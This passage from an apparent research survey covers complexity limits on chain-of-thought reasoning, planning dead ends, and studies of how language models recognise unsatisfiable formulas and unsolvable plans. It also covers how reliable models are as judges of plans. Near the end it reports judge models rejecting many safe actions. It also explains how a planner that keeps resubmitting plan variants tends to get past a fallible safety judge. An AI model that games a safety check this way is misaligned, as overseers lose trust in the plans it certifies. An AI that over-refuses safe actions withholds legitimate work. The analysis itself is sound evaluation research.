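A chain of polynomial length is enough to search a listed graph or solve a game on one. Unless P equals NP, it isn't enough for every claim about combinations, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer and its whole chain in polynomial time. Exhaustive checking works in principle, but the chain becomes too long. At one token per combination and a thousand tokens a second, checking every combination of the 40 files would take about 35 years. No polynomial chain can decide all compactly described games against an opponent,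 whether or not P equals NP, because these include problems complete for exponential time, which are provably outside P.

Even problems in P can require long chains of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for transformers in which each head reads a single position. For parity, the median of a list and the middle digit of a product, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length. Reachability in a network with V points and E links needs a chain on the order of E log V, and that length is enough. With 500 states as points and 1,000 actions as links, E log V is about 9,000, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

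The proof starts from a chain that grows more slowly than the input. Some input symbols can then be fixed so that they hold the attention of every head at every step, which leaves the remaining symbols with no influence on the answer. Such a chain cannot compute parity, because parity is undetermined until every bit is known. The argument does not apply to the condition "no item is forbidden", because fixing one forbidden item settles the answer.

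Experiments by Amiri and colleagues are consistent with these bounds. Small transformers had to decide reachability in networks of 5 to 35 points. Without a chain, they did no better than chance on all but the smallest networks, and with a full-length chain they were always right. Transformers computing the parity of strings of up to 500 bits could skip some intermediate results, but training succeeded only when the chain kept at least about one in three.

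These bounds apply to worst-case inputs and hard attention, and it is an open question whether another kind of transformer could learn much shorter chains. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) observes that few lower bounds on chain length are known. He and colleagues add that if a chain raises accuracy above the limit for a single pass, no shallow computation could have produced it, even approximately, so its tokens have to build on one another.

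A network can learn to do this from rewards for final answers alone. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task where the input gives a starting point and the links of two separate chains of points, in any order. The network must name the end of the starting point's chain. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can always do this immediately or after a constant number of steps. But a one-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes down each point as it follows the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training a simplified transformer leads to this method, which then works from starting points further from the end than those in training. The training data must include enough easy cases that start near the end, because learning becomes infeasible for long chains as the share of these cases goes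 to zero.

### Whether the chains themselves generalize

A chain of thought also lengthens the network's input, so the network may fail on chains longer than any in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask which chains an idealised learner would continue correctly at greater lengths. They prove that C-RASP programs with a fixed vocabulary can write chains that solve only problems in TC0. For a problem outside TC0, the idealised learner fails at some test lengths, however long its training inputs become.

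This result is surprising because theorists had explained the success of chains of thought by their power to go beyond TC0. Suitable weights exist, but training is no longer guaranteed to find them. One obstacle is the flip-flop problem again, since the network must find the last time the head visited a position to continue a Turing machine's run. The other is copying arbitrary strings.

Kraus and colleagues overcome both with a special format. Each tape position gets a signpost, a unique token that serves as its address, so the chain can refer to the position directly. The number of signposts must grow with the problem. The chain must also record changes, such as "0 to 1", instead of values, and only when a value changes. Counting is then enough to recover a position's current value, as it was in well-formed planning domains.

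With this format, the idealised learner can generalize on anything a computer can compute. The chain is longer than the computation only by a constant factor, plus some extra length for the input. The format doesn't shorten the computation, so a search that takes exponentially many steps still needs an exponentially long chain.

The experiments used networks with 25 million parameters, trained on problems of length up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. On parity, recording changes gave good results at twice the training length, while the ordinary format failed. On tracking permutations of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding change records improved the results further. These figures come from the best three training runs for each format. Signposts also helped three older open-weight language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters,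 when the examples in the prompt included them.

The result of Ran-Milo and colleagues is consistent with this. Every point in their networks has its own token, and the harder test cases need more steps but no new tokens.

A real model has a limited context, so it would need only a finite supply of signposts. Kraus and colleagues consider the change records harder to apply to real problems, because those have no tape. For a plan, the equivalent would be to number the steps and write after each one which facts changed, with their old and new values.

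### Checking a finished plan and checking one step

An agent that builds a plan step by step would ideally know after each step whether a safe plan is still possible. Being able to check finished plans doesn't guarantee that it can tell. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a reduction from circuit satisfiability, the problem of whether any input makes a given circuit output 1.

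Their construction takes any circuit ψ with inputs u and adds one more input, x₀, to form

C = x₀ OR ψ(u).

Suppose an agent sets x₀ = 1 to ask a human to take over, which is always acceptable. Otherwise, its remaining choices u must satisfy ψ. Each step fixes one more choice and is sound if the remaining choices can still be made acceptably.

Checking a finished plan takes only one run of the circuit. At the start, a safe plan exists because the agent can ask for help. Suppose its first step is to set x₀ = 0, which rules out asking for help. This step is sound exactly when a safe plan remains, which means that some u satisfies ψ. Judging whether even this first step is sound is therefore as hard as circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete, and judging that it is unsound is coNP-complete.

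A critic that only occasionally catches unsound steps would face the same problem. Suppose it never rejects a sound step and rejects each unsound step with a probability of at least 1%. In 110 independent runs, it would reject an unsound step at least once with a probability of at least two thirds. If an efficient critic like this existed for all such problems, randomised programs could solve every coNP problem in polynomial time with errors in only one direction, which most theorists think is impossible. The same is true if the 1% shrinks as the problem grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial.

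Many tasks have a good test for single steps, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that such a test is all the critic needs. In programming, type checks and visible tests give some evidence about an unfinished change, though they don't guarantee that it can still lead to a correct program. The theorem also assumes that the critic never rejects a sound step. Without that assumption, a trivial critic could catch every unsound step by rejecting all steps.

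### Typical cases and cautious judges

All these classifications describe the hardest inputs. A modern solver would normally solve the 40-file problem in a fraction of a second, because it can discard huge groups of combinations at once. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that planning programs also work well in many domains, even though the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and reports Bylander's explanation that the successful programs exploit the structure of particular domains.

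*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) sorts planning problems into four classes according to their dead ends. In the easiest, the agent can undo every action. In the second, it can't undo some actions, but they do no harm. The third class has dead ends that a quick test always recognises, and the fourth has dead ends that the test misses.

The quick test ignores every effect that makes a fact false. If the goal is still out of reach, the state is a dead end, provided that no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false. But the test can miss dead ends. For example, an agent that needs two purchases and has money for one is stuck, but in the simplified problem it can spend the same money twice. An agent that uses the test to judge whether "no safe action remains" will therefore never wrongly conclude that it is stuck, but it may believe in a way out that doesn't exist.

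For safety, a judge should err toward rejecting actions. It can approve an action only after finding a way to stay safe afterwards, and should otherwise answer "not shown safe". If its search is sound, it will never approve a doomed action, however hard the general problem is, but it will reject some safe ones. "Not shown safe" also shouldn't be treated as "no safe action remains", because a search that stops after a minute may have missed a safe action.

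Standard methods for approximating the viability kernel on a finite grid may label unsafe states as safe, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). The paper's own method overestimates the set of doomed states at every grid resolution, so a coarse grid restricts movement more than necessary but doesn't compromise safety. This restriction can be a serious problem. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) warns that the simplifications that make inevitable collisions computable can lead to overly conservative driving among other road users.

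A cautious judge can sometimes replace a PSPACE-complete question with one that a single pass can express. *The FF Planning System* (2011) discusses sufficient but not necessary conditions for a planning problem to have no dead ends. One relies on inverse actions. If the agent can always undo its actions, it can return to the start, so it can never get stuck if a plan existed there. "Every listed action has a listed inverse" has the same form as "every listed action breaks a listed rule", and two attention layers can check it. Deleting the backups fails this test. Compressing the logs seems to pass, but the agent must also be able to decompress them when it needs to, and that takes disk space.

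## How well language models recognise that no solution exists

Worst-case results don't establish how well language models do on problems of ordinary size. Researchers measure this with puzzles that a conventional program can settle, mostly in satisfiability and planning. Both involve conditions that must hold for every possibility, without a list of the possibilities.

A satisfiability puzzle consists of variables, each true or false, and clauses such as "A or B or not C". An assignment gives every variable a value, and the formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. "This formula is unsatisfiable" means that every assignment makes at least one clause false. Even a formula with 25 variables has more than 33.5 million assignments. In a planning problem, "no plan exists" means that every sequence of actions either contains an impossible step or fails to reach the goal.

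An exception to either condition is a solution. A model misses an exception if it answers "unsatisfiable" when some assignment works, and raises a false alarm if it answers "satisfiable" when none does. Which error is worse depends on the use. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) mentions analysts who want to certify that no plan of attack on a network exists. A missed exception would leave the network open to attack. When the database agent checks whether any safe way to free disk space remains, a false alarm makes it rely on one that doesn't exist.

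### Pairs of formulas that differ in one place

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas with three variables per clause. They began with random formulas of 75 variables. Whether such a formula is satisfiable depends mainly on how many clauses it has per variable. Nearly all formulas are satisfiable well below 4.26 clauses per variable, and almost none are well above it, because every extra clause rules out more assignments.

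Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so they scored close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable but close to zero at 5 or more, where most formulas are unsatisfiable. A benchmark of formulas with few clauses per variable would have made these models look excellent. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the number of clauses per variable rose, but its answers shifted later and more gradually than the correct answers did.

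To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs. For each number of variables they generated 70 unsatisfiable formulas, and gave each one a satisfiable partner by making a single edit, such as reversing one "not" or deleting one clause. The two formulas are almost identical, so counting clauses doesn't help to tell them apart. Their score, the accurate differentiation rate, is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both formulas correctly. It exposes habits that ordinary accuracy conceals:

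| Way of answering | Satisfiable formulas right | Unsatisfiable formulas right | Accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Never wrong on satisfiable formulas, often wrong on the others | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

On the smallest formulas, with 5 or 10 variables, paired scores were close to 100%. At 25 variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of about 50%, and models without reasoning training typically got both answers right in fewer than 20% of pairs. Tossing a coin would get both right in 25% of pairs. These models did worse because a model that nearly always gives the same answer gets one of the two wrong in nearly every pair.

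GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables, so it must have recognised at least 79% of the unsatisfiable formulas. At 50 variables it scored 35%, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The 35% must refer only to finished runs, since a model that finishes a fifth of its runs cannot get a third of all pairs right. If GPT-5 attempted all 70 pairs, the score is based on at most 14 of them. The low completion rate is therefore a firmer finding than the score. Unfinished runs are also not errors in the same sense as wrong answers, because a model that runs out of time has not given an answer.

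The same problem can be harder for a model in another form. Zhang and colleagues translated the formulas into questions about whether a given number of points in a network can touch every link. GPT-5's paired score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. The standard translation turns 25 variables and 90 clauses into a network of 320 points, so the longer input may explain part of the fall.

### Formulas that need no trial and error

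Conventional programs easily solve formulas with two variables per clause, so the general hardness of satisfiability can't fully explain a model's errors on them. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 handled pairs of these formulas well up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. Claude Opus 4 failed almost entirely beyond 10 variables.

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, designed two-variable formulas in which a solver only has to follow implications. The clause "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true. In their unsatisfiable formulas, one chain of such steps leads from a statement to its negation, and another chain leads back. The statement can then be neither true nor false. The researchers put the clauses into everyday language, for example as rules about which team people belong to, and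 asked each model 60 questions at each length:

| Clauses | Qwen3-Next | GPT-OSS | Two Phi reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 92% | 83% and 95% |
| 20 | 97% | 93% | 42% and 15% |
| 50 | 82% | 57% | 3% and 0% |
| 100 | 77% | 40% | 0% and 0% |

All of these are reasoning models, and even the longest formulas have only about 100 clauses. The figures are the share of unsatisfiable formulas that each model recognised, so they measure only false alarms.

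A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no reasoning training recognised none of the unsatisfiable formulas with five clauses. On one set of satisfiable formulas with ten clauses, it correctly answered "satisfiable" every time, but the assignment it gave satisfied the formula in only 1.7% of cases. Its answers evidently didn't depend on having found a solution.

### Trying assignments instead of deriving a contradiction

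Trying a few assignments cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable. A proof has to deal with many assignments at once, usually by splitting the possibilities into cases. Take the two files from the previous section, where at least one file stays, at least one goes, and each stays if the other does:

1. Suppose A stays. Then B stays too, which breaks the rule that at least one file goes.
2. Suppose A goes. Then B has to stay, because at least one file stays. But if B stays, so does A, which contradicts the supposition.

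The two cases each cover half of the combinations, so no combination is left out. Someone who only tries combinations might see three fail and still expect the fourth to work.

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) looked for this difference in the chains of thought of five open-weight models. They used a pattern-matching program to label each sentence by its role, such as assigning values, checking clauses or searching for a contradiction. Chains that wrongly ended in "satisfiable" contained less searching for contradictions and more checking of candidate assignments than chains that correctly ended in "unsatisfiable".

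Llama3-70B shows the problem most clearly. At difficulty levels where it had mixed success, it was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas but only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. Of its finished answers on the unsatisfiable formulas, 80% were false claims of satisfiability. The real gap is probably wider, because the model had to supply a working assignment to be right on a satisfiable formula but only had to give the correct verdict on an unsatisfiable one.

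It is less certain that the model chooses the wrong method at the start. A classifier using the mix and order of roles in the whole chain, without features that reveal the answer, still ranked a wrong chain above a right one about 80% to 90% of the time. When it saw only the sentences before the answer, that fell to 51% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the difference therefore appears only as the model commits to its answer.

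An experiment with prompts provides better evidence that the method matters. Sourav and Balwani retested Llama3-70B on unsatisfiable formulas that the model had judged correctly 13.3% of the time. A prompt that only asked the model to try again carefully corrected 6 of the model's 52 false claims of satisfiability. Another prompt told the model to split on a variable, follow the forced consequences in each case, look for a clause that had become impossible to satisfy, and claim "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment. This prompt corrected 44 of the 52 and raised accuracy to 85.0%.

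This prompt also included a warning that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and the researchers tested it only on unsatisfiable formulas. A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would therefore have scored 100%. Without a matching set of satisfiable formulas, it's unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from a new bias toward that answer. The researchers also didn't check whether the model's proofs were valid.

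Some language models don't have this habit, including some small ones. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have far fewer parameters than Llama3-70B, recognised nearly all of the same unsatisfiable formulas without any special prompt.

### Goals that no plan can reach

Planning tests show a similar tendency not to report that a task has no solution. For *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 planning tasks in plain language. A program checked every action against the task's formal model, which was hidden from the language model. Ten tasks had no solution. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing, and in another, a server had too little capacity for the traffic it had to take over.

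The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. In some runs, the models were prompted for a complete plan using one of six methods. In others, an agent carried out one action at a time, and an impossible action ended the episode. In every set-up, the instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

| Set-up | Episodes with an unsolvable task | Recognised as unsolvable |
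|---|---|---|
| Complete plan, six prompting methods | 240 | 22 |
| Basic agent | 40 | 5 |
| Agent that notes lessons from its badly formed commands | 40 | 5 |
| Agent with a critic | 40 | 0 |

The total is 32 out of 360, or 8.9%. Even that may overstate the models' ability, because 13 of the 22 successes with complete plans came from one task, in which a robot had no free gripper and so couldn't pick anything up. The possible opening moves are enough to show that this task is unsolvable, whereas the missing truck matters only later in the plan.

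The models wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 episodes. Across the whole experiment, 32 of the 33 declarations that no plan existed were correct. Such a declaration is therefore good evidence that a task is unsolvable, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a plan exists.

The critic was a separate call to the same model, which reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it. It received only the information the agent already had and couldn't inspect the current state. Its task was also hard, because each step may be possible even though no sequence of steps reaches the goal, and judging whether a step leaves any solution open can be as hard as finding one (see the previous section). The difference between five detections and none in 40 episodes could be chance. But the critic didn't help on solvable tasks either. About two thirds of those episodes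 ended with an impossible action whether or not the agent had a critic, and the share that ran out of steps rose from 0.6% to 15% with the critic.

About nine in ten agents that failed to recognise an unsolvable task then attempted an impossible action. The researchers treat such an action as a safety violation because it might be illegal or dangerous in a real system. However, impossible goals may not be the cause, since the agents also attempted impossible actions in most episodes with a solvable task.

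These results resemble an older one. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 100 block-stacking problems that they had made impossible by adding a requirement to the goal. It recognised 27% of them as impossible, whereas earlier models generally recognised none. In 54% of cases it wrote a full plan anyway, and in the rest it returned an empty one. On solvable problems of the same size, it found a correct plan 97.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with random strings, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

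### What can ever become true

Plans and formulas leave the model to produce a whole solution. ACPBench-Hard, a planning benchmark, also has shorter questions about what can ever happen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed how models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, answered its eight kinds of question. Three kinds concern the whole space of possible futures:

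- **Facts.** The model must work out which facts can hold in any state that is reachable from the current one. It answers with one fact or "None".
- **Actions.** It must work out whether an action can ever become applicable, and answers with one action or "None".
- **Landmarks.** It must name a fact that has to hold at some point in every valid plan.

"This fact can never hold" is true only if the fact is false in every reachable state. Other questions on the benchmark concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what one action would change.

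Huang and colleagues used a method from educational testing, which estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. They compared an account with a single planning ability with accounts that had several. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities, both of which a model needs for a right answer:

P(right) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

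Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much the question demands of each. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of a right answer is their product, 0.09. Even if the stronger ability were perfect, the probability would rise only to 0.1.

They call the two abilities operational reasoning, which is mostly about single steps, and structural enumeration, which is about reachability and landmarks. The estimated effects on each are very different:

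| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of the logarithm of size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning before answering | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Keeping notes on the search in files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

This result calls for caution, partly because the table describes estimated abilities, not scores. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the questions about facts correctly, about twice the paper's reported average of 28.5% for such questions. Scores on reachability therefore improve with scale, but in the analysis, the improvement comes from operational reasoning, which these questions also require. Another reason for caution is that adding a second ability improved predictions of unseen answers only slightly, from 84.7% to 86.1% correct.

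The questions about actions contribute little to the estimates because hardly any model could answer them. Average accuracy on them was only 2.9%. On yes-or-no versions of the same kind of question, accuracy was about 62%, not far above guessing. The yes-or-no form requires much less work because it supplies a candidate answer, so the model does not have to find the right item among all the possible ones.

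Huang and colleagues then tested whether enumeration was the obstacle by adding lists of reachable states to the prompt. A complete and correct list raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the questions about facts from 56.9% to 70.0%. A partial list lowered accuracy below that of the same prompt without a list. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. Over the whole benchmark, the final answer was correct whenever the program's enumeration was correct.

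### When models give up too soon

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that explicitly offering "no solution" as an answer, which might counter models' reluctance to give it, can lead them to give it when a solution exists. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on problems about matching people according to their preferences.

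Suppose doctors rank hospitals and hospitals rank doctors, with ties allowed. A matching is super-stable if, for every doctor and hospital not matched to each other, at least one strictly prefers their own partner. If two doctors and two hospitals are all indifferent, no matching is super-stable, because nobody strictly prefers their partner. The claim that no super-stable matching exists covers every possible matching, and there are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten doctors with ten hospitals. A known algorithm nevertheless settles the question quickly, so worst-case hardness would not explain a model's failure on this problem.

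When the prompt allowed models to report that no solution existed, they recognised more of the impossible problems. But they also started to call solvable problems impossible, and their accuracy on those fell. In the terms used for formulas, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more exceptions. A developer who tested the new prompt only on impossible problems would not have seen the drop in accuracy on solvable ones.

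The bias changed direction again when the models chose from a list of matchings. No model chose "none of the above" when the list included a valid matching, but the models chose it too rarely when every option was wrong. Instead, they usually picked a matching that met a weaker version of the requirement. Perhaps models tend to give whichever answer is easier to produce, though Hosseini and colleagues did not test this explanation. Declaring failure is easier than constructing a matching, but when the options are listed, picking a plausible one is easier than ruling them all out.

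A simpler task from the same study shows missed exceptions directly. Models are given comparisons, such as "a is better than b" and "b is better than c", and must say whether one item is preferred to another. The answer is undetermined only if no chain of comparisons connects the two items in either direction. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and reported no chain when there was one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake, asserting a preference that the comparisons didn't support.

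Feedback can help when a model proposes a flawed matching, because a checker can point to a doctor and a hospital who would rather be matched with each other, and the model can try to repair it. If the model wrongly declares that no matching exists, the checker has no proposal to criticise. Hosseini and colleagues saw this in two-sided matching, where two further attempts with feedback hardly improved the results. In markets where people trade houses, models usually proposed an allocation, and feedback helped substantially.

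### Wandering where a search should be systematic

The studies so far suggest that models often fail to cover all the possibilities. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models generally have this weakness. They describe the models as wandering, which means skipping some branches and revisiting others, rather than searching systematically, which means visiting every relevant possibility and keeping track of those already visited. In one number puzzle, a model repeated the same loop of attempts 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

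They illustrate the consequences with a simple model. Imagine a tree of yes-or-no decisions that is d levels deep and has solutions at m of its ends. If the search keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each decision, the probability of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95, which means one slip in 20 decisions, the formula gives these values:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
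|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

The decline is exponential, but with ten solutions it isn't visible at shallow depths. A benchmark of small problems with many solutions could therefore make a careless searcher look perfect. The formula assumes that slips are independent and equally likely at every level, and it doesn't account for solutions in the same part of the tree sharing branches. Real models also go back and correct some of their slips, so the formula illustrates a possible pattern of failure but can't predict when a given model will fail.

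To test the idea, Lu and colleagues asked six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. As the number of orderings grew, the share that each model found eventually fell, and it fell sooner for smaller models. The task requires completeness, as checking a universal condition does, but every instance had solutions, so no model had to judge that there were none.

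A wandering search finds nothing when a problem has no solution, so the verdict "no solution" is correct. But if there is one solution at depth 50, the same formula gives a 92% chance that the search misses it and leads to the same verdict. Finding nothing is therefore very weak evidence that no solution exists, even though the model would score 100% on a test made up entirely of unsolvable problems.

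Wandering should therefore lead to missed exceptions, as it seems to have done when GPT-5.2 gave up too early on chains of comparisons. But it doesn't explain why Llama3-70B claimed that unsatisfiable formulas were satisfiable. No search can find an assignment that doesn't exist, so the model must also accept a candidate that fails, either by checking it wrongly or by giving an answer that its own work doesn't support. Lu and colleagues list both errors separately from skipped branches. The two problems need different remedies, because a program that tests each proposed solution will stop the false claims but won't reveal what the search missed.

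### Do the results apply to stronger models?

Many of the most striking figures come from models that were already old when the studies appeared. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without reasoning training because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models, so their 8.9% figure is a poor guide to current agents. Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models of modest size and acknowledge that larger proprietary models might behave differently. The newest closed model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, which is well short of the strongest models of late 2026.

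The studies contain evidence that better training reduces the problem. GPT-5 classified most pairs correctly at a size where models without reasoning training did worse than chance, and two small Qwen3 models had almost none of Llama3-70B's difficulty with unsatisfiable formulas. The tendency to answer "satisfiable" therefore varies between models and doesn't follow from having a fixed number of layers. The many AI-generated proofs of 2026 are also evidence that the strongest models can derive a contradiction.

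Better models still do worse on larger problems. GPT-5 mostly ran out of time when the number of variables doubled from 25 to 50. GPT-5.2 was good at recognising impossible matchings with 10 participants, apparently because it could search nearly all the possibilities, but with 30 it did no better than the other models. Letting it write code helped on small problems, where its programs could try every matching. On larger problems, the programs often exceeded the 20-minute limit or wrongly reported that no solution existed, even though a fast algorithm was available.

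Newer models will probably start to fail only at larger sizes than these, so a test at 25 variables may soon be too easy to be informative. These studies can't show how far the limit has moved. The limit also depends on the kind of problem, since a long formula with an obvious contradiction can be easier than a short one whose clauses conflict only in combination.

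## What it takes to certify that a plan is safe

A reviewer who has read the database agent's plan and seen nothing wrong can report "I found no problem", "a problem is unlikely" or "there is no problem", and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

"I found no problem" describes a search. A reviewer who read only the first page could truthfully say it, so it means little without a record of which steps and rules the reviewer checked. "A problem is unlikely" is a claim about frequencies, and it depends on how often the reviewer misses a real exception in plans like this one and how often such plans are unsafe. "There is no problem" is the universal condition itself, and establishing it requires either an error-free check of every case or a proof.

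### The arithmetic of a 200-step plan

Suppose a judge checks every step of a 200-step plan and rejects the plan if any step looks unsafe. It misses 2% of exceptions (unsafe steps) and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe steps. Assume that its errors are independent and that every unsafe plan contains exactly one exception.

A safe plan passes only if none of its 200 steps causes a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The judge therefore rejects 18% of safe plans. An unsafe plan passes if the judge misses the exception and raises no false alarm on the other 199 steps, which has a probability of about 1.6%. If 10% of plans are unsafe, 10,000 plans divide up like this:

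| | Submitted | Certified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | 9,000 | 7,368 | 1,632 |
| Unsafe plans | 1,000 | 16 | 984 |

About 0.2% of the certified plans are unsafe, or one in 450. Most of the rejected plans are safe.

The 0.2% depends on what share of the submitted plans are unsafe. If 90% were unsafe, 15% of the plans the same judge certified would be unsafe. Longer plans also produce more false alarms. With 1,000 steps instead of 200, the judge would reject 63% of safe plans. To reject only 1% of safe 200-step plans, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 20,000 steps, but a judge that approves steps more readily usually misses more exceptions too.

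These figures also assume that plans reach the judge at random. Suppose instead that a planner submits 1,000 unsafe variants of one plan. About 20 get past the exception check, and about 16 of those also avoid a false alarm, so every certified plan is unsafe. If the planner stops at the first approval, it has an even chance of getting an unsafe plan certified within 42 attempts. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a program that keeps revising a plan until the judge approves it will also tend to end with a plan whose faults the judge can't detect.

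### What tests and repeated votes can establish

A developer could estimate the miss rate by giving the judge 300 plans that each contain a known exception. If the judge catches them all, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a judge with that rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after n tests without a miss is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests with no misses.

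Only test plans that contain an exception count towards the sample size n, since a plan without one can't show whether the judge misses exceptions. The exceptions must also resemble those the judge will meet in use. This is hard to ensure if a planner keeps revising its plans in response to the judge's verdicts.

A majority vote over several runs of the judge can't catch exceptions that the model always misses. If three runs were independent and each missed 2% of exceptions, at least two of them would miss the same exception only 0.12% of the time. But runs of one model have the same training and usually the same prompt. Suppose half of that 2% are exceptions the model misses on every run, perhaps because it doesn't know that a certain command copies data to a supplier. The vote then misses at least 1% of exceptions, however many runs it counts.

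An older paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), compares voting with checking on 100 block-stacking problems. GPT-4 solved 40% of them on a single try, and taking the most common of 15 answers raised this only to 42%. When a conventional program checked the 15 answers and accepted any correct one, GPT-4 solved 68%. Voting was at some disadvantage because a problem can have several correct plans, which split the vote.

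Being right once is also easier than being right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on a stricter score that requires a model to stay right over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures don't transfer directly to written plans. But small error rates accumulate in the same way over the steps of a plan. A judge that assesses each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would assess every step of a 200-step plan correctly only 0.2% of the time.

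### Models as judges of plans

Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's two error rates when it judged proposed solutions to three tasks: stacking blocks, stacking blocks with misleading names for the actions and facts, and colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour.

| Task | Invalid solutions accepted | Valid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 18.6% | 15.5% |
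| Block stacking, misleading names | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| Network colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |

The judge is nearly useless on the version with misleading names, even though it looks strict. Its accuracy was 79.6%, compared with the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, by telling it exactly how to judge. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state. If it judged its plan to be wrong, it wrote a new one, for up to ten rounds. The first attempts were right about 56% of the time. The final accuracy depended heavily on the judging instructions:

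| Instructions for judging | Final plans that were correct |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% |
| Without the description of the actions | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-part procedure | 64.0% |
| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% |

Asking the model in general terms to verify the plan by reasoning barely helped. Most of the benefit came from making it go through the whole domain and keep a running record of the state.

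The judge most often erred by accepting a faulty plan, and it very rarely rejected a correct one. When the judging prompt included worked examples, a vote among five runs raised final accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6%. A vote between two runs reached 84.5%. Bohnet and colleagues counted a tie as a rejection, so with two runs, one vote against the plan was enough to reject it. On a comparable set of problems, feedback from a program that judged every plan correctly brought final accuracy to 92.7%.

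Newer models miss few dangerous actions but raise many false alarms. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) asked models whether single household actions were safe in a described room. Half of the 1,000 actions were unsafe, such as wiping a hot stove burner.

| Model | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
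| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% |

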